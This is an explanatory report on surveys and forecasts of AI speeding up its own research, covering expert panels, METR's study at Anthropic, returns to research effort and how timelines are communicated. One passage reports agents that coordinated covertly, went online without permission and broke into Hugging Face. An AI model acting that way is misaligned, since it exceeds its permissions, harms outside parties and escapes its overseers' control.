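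Participants read an argument, attributed to "some people", that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Participants were then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

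The 299 answers appear in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) has the 2016 answers to the same question.

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

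The 53% is the sum of the top three rows for 2023, including "about even". That answer starts at 41%, so it is unclear how many of the people who chose it put the chance above 50%. Only 29% chose "likely" or "quite likely", the same share as in 2016, and 47% chose "unlikely" or "quite unlikely". With 299 answers, random variation could move the 53% by nearly six points in either direction.

Respondents could think the argument "quite likely" to be correct without expecting an explosion. The argument starts from AI already doing nearly all research and development, which they might doubt will ever happen, and it concludes only that progress "could" become ten times faster. But the question asks about technological progress in general, which would need far more than faster progress in AI to speed up tenfold. Some people who expected an intelligence explosion in the narrower sense may therefore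 have answered "unlikely".

Other participants in the 2023 survey estimated the chance that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically, for instance tenfold, if high-level machine intelligence arrived. Their median was 20% within two years of its arrival and 80% within thirty. Another group estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions, with a median of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. So the typical respondent expected human-level AI to transform technology eventually, but thought a rapid change unlikely.

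### Experts, superforecasters and the public

More recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

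| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take human experts eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median length of task AI will manage at that success rate by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Average expected importance of AI by 2040, on a scale that ends at 10 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

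The public expected slower progress than the other groups, but only slightly slower for the rest of 2026. The large differences were in forecasts for later years. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did. This was unusual, because in an earlier round the institute found that experts tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed.

The panel was much more cautious about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050,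 with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century and leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. A single forecaster with these numbers would put the overall probability of AGI at about 20% by 2039 and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that TED-AI, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2028.

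Two features of the question push LEAP's dates later. A system a company kept for its own research would not count, however capable, and most panelists would have to agree that the threshold had been reached. These conditions could plausibly explain a delay of some years, but hardly two decades.

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people can misread forecasts of what a panel will think. Participants considered "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI by 2030, and predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each one when the time came. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress would be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected that share of panelists to misjudge it as rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed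 this out.

The institute also worked with METR on a small pilot survey about automated AI research. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was to cause a rapid acceleration, and how various hypothetical test results would change their answers (METR, 2025). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes the forecasts as an 8% to 20% chance that growth in "effective compute" would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with improvements in how efficiently AI uses it.

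METR's later study of Anthropic makes that 8% forecast look low, but does not settle it, because the study covers a single company and its central estimate falls short of tripling.

### Who answers, and how quickly the answers age

About 14% of the researchers Field and colleagues invited gave an interview, and 15% of those Grace and colleagues could reach answered the survey. The interview sample is the weaker of the two, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on AI for research or had thought about intelligence explosions, and relied partly on personal networks. They do not claim that their results represent AI researchers in general. Their study is good evidence of the reasons researchers give, but not of how many hold each view.

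Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone whose address they could find, offered $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large, and notes that a later survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people quit because the questions annoyed them.

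About 85% of the researchers contacted did not reply, and their opinions are unknown. The low response rate biases the results only if their views differ from those of the people who replied. Only about 10% of respondents were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so this group did not dominate the survey. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and expected human-level AI sooner, so their lower response rate probably made the combined date slightly too late.

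LEAP has a different problem. Its members agree to answer long questionnaires repeatedly, and many in the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age, but this doesn't correct for the group's greater interest in forecasting.

Surveys of how much AI helps researchers now are also less reliable than they look. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI had increased the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR asked about value because people tend to think about speed, which can rise much more than value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of a week, when the project hardly needed one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic's researchers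 estimated their own productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold, but considers this likely to be an overestimate.

Answers about AI also go out of date quickly. In 2024, the eight researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* all said that automation over the next five years would concentrate on work like coding and debugging and would not extend to forming hypotheses or analyzing results. Two years later, Claude was already outperforming human researchers at some research decisions. The 2023 survey's date for machines that could do every task was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's, though the date had moved only one year between 2016 and 2022. Grace ran the survey again in 2024.

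Some LEAP forecasts became outdated even faster. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the problems in a difficult coding test by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. On May 8, 2026, while the eighth round was still open, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of three hours and six minutes at 80% reliability, which was longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

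In February the institute published a round that included the question of when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the summary of that round left out the nuance of the full report. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute had announced by July that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

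The surveys' age does not fully explain the gap between them and the shortest forecasts. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI in spring 2026, when Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an Automated Coder within a few years. The experts who had also answered in mid-2025 raised their estimate of AI's importance by only 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, over nine months of rapid progress.

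## Why do experts disagree about how soon and how fast?

Forecasters who expect superintelligence within two years and those who expect it decades later often agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how much AI already speeds up research, whether the speedup would feed on itself once AI did all the research, and how quickly the world outside the AI companies would change. Measurements from 2026 have narrowed the first disagreement. The second depends largely on a quantity, r, that researchers have estimated only roughly.

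### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. A week after they finished, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which led several forecasters to predict earlier dates.

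The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it stressed how uncertain this estimate was. If the estimate is taken literally, other causes would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level, and AI would have raised it from there to 1.9 times, a speedup from AI of about 1.6 times.

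Employees gave far higher figures in informal Slack polls, where users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because the company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as one person does. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Staff also told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, although there were signs that this would change soon.

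Other measures of productivity have similar problems. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as they had before AI, but Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times the code would still make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said an earlier claim of a fourfold gain could mean that AI was as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour, and called this very unlikely. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its May survey, possibly because they knew how often people overestimate AI's effect on their work.

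Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the study. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

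Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than they would like. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models. It also criticized its host, concluding that the risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Even the unredacted evidence can be read in more than one way. The index measures well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models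 make that argument much harder to sustain. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well.

A jump could come from something a company cannot keep repeating. Before METR's study, Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute answers part of this objection, but money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments. The evidence that Anthropic has sped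 up is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data suggest an even sharper change, though its connection to automation is less certain. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. The model's average error is called its loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's code that was excluded from their training.

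GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began solving major open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next piece of code was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options. For the model that scored 0.76, it was equivalent to a choice among about 2.1.

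Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A developer starting at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, and in about three years at the old one.

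OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary causes could account for nearly all of it. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to run it on. Progress would slow again once the company had used up the backlog.

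The earlier line is also a poor guide to how fast OpenAI was improving. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, especially teaching models to reason step by step, and this barely shows up in pretraining loss. So a sevenfold change in the slope does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

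Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it could be, because OpenAI kept only a small amount of data out of training. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces after GPT-4, which could distort comparisons with its oldest models. That would affect the years before 2026 more than the recent bend.

The loss figures support the expectation of rapid near-term progress, whatever its cause, but they are weak evidence that a feedback loop has begun. Pachocki bases his case for such a loop on mathematics, where a single better model suddenly produced a stream of major results. He thinks AI could conceivably bring a similar stream of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, though he accepts that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

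### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If AI research relies on experiments, an AI that replaces researchers has to know which ones to run. Many of the doubts about automation concern this skill, which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested in *TasteVal*. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments for both, so neither could gain an advantage by being the better programmer.

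Researchers compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts on each task. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A typical expert would presumably have fallen further behind.

This is some of the strongest evidence against the view that the need for research judgment will delay automation for many years. It also bears on whether a shortage of computing power will delay it, since better choices get more out of the same hardware. But there were only eight tasks, and the researchers had already chosen the problems. A company also needs someone to decide which problems deserve a year's work and to notice when the whole approach is wrong.

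Better tests may be hard to make. In November, METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### When would progress feed on itself?

If AI did all AI research, each improvement in AI would be like adding researchers to work on the next one. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each improvement would also take more work than the last. The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect is stronger.

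If a company doubles its research workforce and then keeps it the same size, progress speeds up at first, then slows as ideas get harder to find. r is the number of times capability can double before progress falls back to its old pace. In a fully automated company, each doubling of capability doubles the workforce again. If r is above 1, the new workers arrive before the benefit of the last group has worn off, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is below 1, they arrive too late and progress slows.

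Chan and colleagues express this as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much output rises as more researchers work at once, and r is λ divided by β. When AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A.

In the simplest case, λ equals 1, so research output is proportional to research labour. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), and each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes 4.5 months, the estimate Chan and colleagues use for how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

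| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | About 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 45 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 20 years |

A fairly small difference in r therefore separates an intelligence explosion from two decades of slowing progress. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that doubling its capability has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, that r never changes, and that computing power and data never run short. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because the efficiency of computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

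### How good are the estimates of r?

Chan and colleagues rely on work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean explosive progress in all three. However, the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the subfields the data are also compatible with progress that fizzles out.

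Using the averages of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. The pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation again assumes full automation and no other obstacles.

Their averages imply an r of about 1.4, but they also give λ a value of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. The economic model that Ord describes rules this out, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate results. If λ is 1 instead and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes nearly two years. That is still an explosion by most people's standards, so λ matters less than whether r is above 1.

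The estimates of r may be too high. AI companies greatly increased their computing power during the years that the data cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If computing power grew more slowly, discoveries like that would help less.

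Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection in principle but thinks its effect is small. In his invented example, a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Anyone who compares algorithms across that range will credit better ideas with gains that came from more computing power. A company that measures its progress every few months mostly avoids this error, because its training runs do not grow much in that time. Davidson guesses that companies do measure progress this way, and asks them to publish data that would show whether he is right.

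Other errors could go in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting paper authors, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Most estimates also cover only pretraining, leaving out later improvements that would raise r. An AI much more intelligent than its predecessor may be worth more than many copies of the old one, which would also raise r.

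Economists have tested models like this one on industries that grow by a few percent a year. Applying them to a workforce that multiplies within months means extrapolating far beyond those cases, and better historical data would not remove the resulting uncertainty.

### Computing power, data and other obstacles

Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, today's rate of efficiency improvement would multiply the number of automated researchers a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Diminishing returns, which r measures, are only one thing that could stop this workforce from speeding up progress.

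An AI that improves itself would also need computing power for its experiments. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu which implies that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms do not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for training as well as for experiments. If a company uses the freed computing power to train a bigger model, it needs bigger experiments to match.

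Researchers do not know whether experiments have to grow like that. Small experiments can mislead because some techniques work only at large scale. But researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and an AI workforce might get better at this. The *TasteVal* results favour the optimists here, but if experiments kept growing, that growth would soon cancel out a single 2.3-fold saving. The saving would have to keep growing too, as it did during 2026.

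Data could become scarce first. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research suits this method too, since an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. Biology suits it less well, because a researcher may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. A data shortage therefore gives more support to Tadepalli's doubts about getting from automated AI research to expertise in every field than to doubts about automating AI research itself.

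A small amount of work that AI cannot do could also hold back everything else. If humans still had to do 5% of a project at their usual speed, the project could never go more than 20 times as fast. Davidson and colleagues modelled this problem in software and hardware, and found that an explosion is still possible in principle if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

Nobody has good data on which tasks AI will still need people for. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. But AI's current failures are weak evidence about what it will fail at in two years.

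METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments and data at Anthropic, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is useful evidence of how soon AI research might be automated, but much weaker evidence of how far an explosion could go, because a workforce of millions might run into limits that a few thousand people with AI assistants never reach. METR said it was not confident in its conclusion. It changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it saw more data, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

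### Why the time per cycle matters

Long training runs can also limit how fast AI improves, and more researchers and better ideas may not remove that limit. If every improvement requires a new model that takes three months to train, a company can complete only four rounds of improvement a year.

Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the "generation time", and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it. In the standard model, any r above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity, where capability rises towards infinity at a definite date. In the table's first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 22 months. The fourteenth doubling takes a week and the twentieth less than two days.

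A singularity requires the time per generation of AI to shrink towards zero, and the size of each improvement matters less. Suppose each generation takes three months and multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16. After a year, AI is about a thousand times as capable as when it started, and the gains are still growing. But capability is finite on every future date, as it would be with any fixed minimum time per generation. Now suppose each generation adds the same amount of capability but takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, infinitely many generations fit into eight months and capability has no limit.

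Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. For example, if capability (A) improves at a rate proportional to A × log(A), it grows as a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The usual equations use a simple power of A, which leaves out this possibility, so modellers may overestimate the chance of a singularity.

Ord acknowledges that few people working on the subject expect real AI to become infinitely capable. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end, probably when companies can no longer shorten the cycle. His argument therefore counts against the most extreme forecasts for the late part of an explosion, but barely affects forecasts for the early part. A thousandfold gain in a year would still be extraordinary, and Ord warns that big jumps between successive models would give society no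 chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful AI.

A company might also improve AI without waiting for a full training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could keep upgrading the same model after pretraining, or use more efficient methods to reach a given ability with less training. They do not know how far either approach could go. The shortest time between one model and the next could be days, or it could be months, which might give governments time to react.

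### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own progress is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Economists call such a loop self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even after the company stops adding human researchers and computing power.

Naam bases his wider case on how AI performs in real research work. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. METR found a similar problem on a smaller scale when it studied code that AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark. About half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the software's maintainers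 to accept.

These results need not conflict with METR's findings at Anthropic. An assistant that is reliable for only 16 minutes at a time can still help a researcher a great deal if someone checks its last task and gives it the next one. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence about how soon research could run without humans than about how fast it is going now.

Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that AI's contribution has not reached the level needed for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The two sides therefore disagree about how far AI still has to go and how quickly it is getting there. Closing a gap of five to ten times would take about 2.3 to 3.3 doublings. If the loop strengthened as quickly as Kokotajlo thought coding uplift was growing in August, doubling every five months, that would take 12 to 17 months. At half that speed, it would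 take two to three years.

Naam's measurements suggest that real-world ability is growing more slowly than the benchmarks imply, which favours the longer estimate or an even longer one. But task length is only one part of the loop, and nobody has published a direct measurement of how quickly the whole loop is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their spending between human staff, experiments and AI that does research, partly because economists need those figures to estimate r.

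### Would the rest of the world change as quickly?

Some experts expect rapid progress in AI but disagree with the most dramatic forecasts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities.

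They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work supports this view, as does METR's warning that its main index covers well-specified tasks. *TasteVal* is evidence against it, because the AI did better than the experts on open-ended tasks. However, AI research may be unusual, because even an open-ended project usually produces a model that someone can test, which is less true of running a school or negotiating a treaty.

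Chan and colleagues accept much of the argument about institutions. They write that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress in general, because people would still have to run physical experiments, build supply chains for new materials, and comply with regulations.

Slow institutions are less of an obstacle inside an AI company, which can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, without persuading a hospital or a government to adopt it. The argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* therefore applies mainly to what happens after AI research is automated, and gives less reason to expect the automation itself to come late.

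Slow adoption may not delay the dangers either. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. AI agents can also affect a company that hasn't adopted them. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

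Although they expect slow change, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They disagree with people who expect an intelligence explosion partly about how much time there will be to build that resilience, which depends on r and the time per cycle.

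## How do experts express uncertainty about dates, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasters know r and the length of each cycle only roughly, so their dates for superintelligence span a wide range. Many who expect automated AI research within a few years also see a fair chance that it will take decades, but the public usually hears a single year. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. He looked mostly at test scores and revenue, which are weak evidence about superintelligence.

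### Ways of stating a timeline

Suppose a forecaster gives the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and leaves 45% for later or never. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, provided no later year gets more than 20%. The chance that the SAR has arrived is 47% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030, so the median is 2030. If asked for a date, the forecaster could say "2027" or "2030", and either year would accurately summarize the forecast, even though the forecaster thinks the SAR probably won't arrive by the end of 2027.

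| Form | In this example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2027 | The 80% chance that 2027 is wrong |
| Median | 2030 | The early peak, and how far the later dates stretch |
| Range | 2027 to 2030 | The 45% chance of a date outside it |
| Percentiles | 25% by spring 2028, 50% by spring 2030 | The shape between and beyond those points |
| Probability by a fixed date | 35% by the end of 2028 | Whether the rest falls in 2029 or after 2050 |
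| Full distribution | All five probabilities | How easily the forecaster would change them |

A forecaster can also attach a condition, such as no deliberate slowdown. This makes clear which circumstances the forecast applies to, but not how likely they are.

A forecast that gives any probability to "never" has no mean date, because averaging requires a date for every outcome. Substituting a distant year for "never" doesn't help much. Moving 5% of the probability from 2030 to the year 3000 would make the mean nearly 50 years later, although the forecast would have barely changed.

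A forecaster's median can move even when nothing surprising happens. If 2027 ends without a SAR and the forecaster learns nothing else, they drop the 20% they had given to a SAR by then and rescale the remaining 80%. The years 2028 to 2030 then add up to about 44%, so the median moves past 2030. The forecaster had put the chance of no SAR by the end of 2027 at 80%, yet someone comparing the two medians might conclude that the original forecast had failed.

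In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, Toby Ord argues against giving single dates. A forecaster who names a year may mean the median of their forecast, but Ord writes that most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

### How readers took AI 2027 for a prediction of 2027

When the AI Futures Project began drafting its scenario in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, but by publication it had moved to 2028. Lifland explains in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that moving the story back by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The group kept 2027, which the whole team still considered the most likely year or close to it, and gave its later medians in a footnote.

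Far more people saw the title than the footnote. Lifland thinks the title helped focus readers on the date more than the group had expected, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median.

The confusion grew when the group published its new model in December 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely for automated coding. It then reported that the "doom timeline" had slipped by about three years, with superintelligence now forecast for 2034. This compared the group's old mode (its most likely year) with its new median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had made the same comparison. Some newspapers had also implied that the group was once confident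 of 2027, or had presented Lifland's figures as Kokotajlo's. The group accepted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Even sympathetic readers made this mistake. One who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog took the update as a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and said they now trusted the group somewhat less. Kokotajlo told another reader that the group's medians were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario.

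Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2031 to January 2035. (Both define AGI as TED-AI.) These are delays of roughly two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, but the years they considered most likely hardly changed. In the AXRP interview, recorded before the group's spring revision, Lifland said that both were still around 2028 or 2029.

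A scenario also has to choose one version of events, which can make its writers look more certain than they are. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will leave it out, although the chance of at least one such event in three years is about two in three. To avoid a story that was too normal, the group included details it thought individually unlikely. Lifland recalled giving the fictional AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The group wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them seem too certain.

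### Why the right tail is so long

Ord's Forethought essay reproduces Kokotajlo's full probability distribution for the arrival of TED-AI, as of early 2026. It peaked in 2028, but he thought there was only a 27% chance of TED-AI by then. His median was 2030, and his central 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He put 28% of the probability on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on all later terms.

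Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast but summarizes it much better than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five years.

The long stretch of late dates, or right tail, exists partly because a forecast made in 2026 can't put a future milestone before 2026 but can put it decades later. Lifland's main reason is that AI companies cannot keep increasing their spending, computing power and research staff at today's rate. If AI has not automated research before that growth slows, every remaining advance will take longer.

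Suppose AI advances by one step a year for the next three years and by one step every four years after that. SAR arrives in three years if it is three steps away, but in 11 if it is five steps away. A modest error about the difficulty therefore becomes a large error about the date, but only on the late side. Kokotajlo and his colleagues told a reader that evidence for later dates might likewise make them less confident, by spreading their uncertainty over more years.

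Long tails also make it misleading to subtract one median from another. In early 2026 Lifland's median was 2032 for the Automated Coder (AC) and 2035 for TED-AI, but he told AXRP that his median for the time between them was about 15 months. These figures are consistent. Suppose two stages each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year. If the stages are independent, the chance that both are quick is 36%, so the median for the pair is 11 years. Lifland thinks the real stages are correlated, since an easy path to automated coding would suggest that the later steps are easy too. Correlation makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

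### One forecaster's spread and disagreement between forecasters

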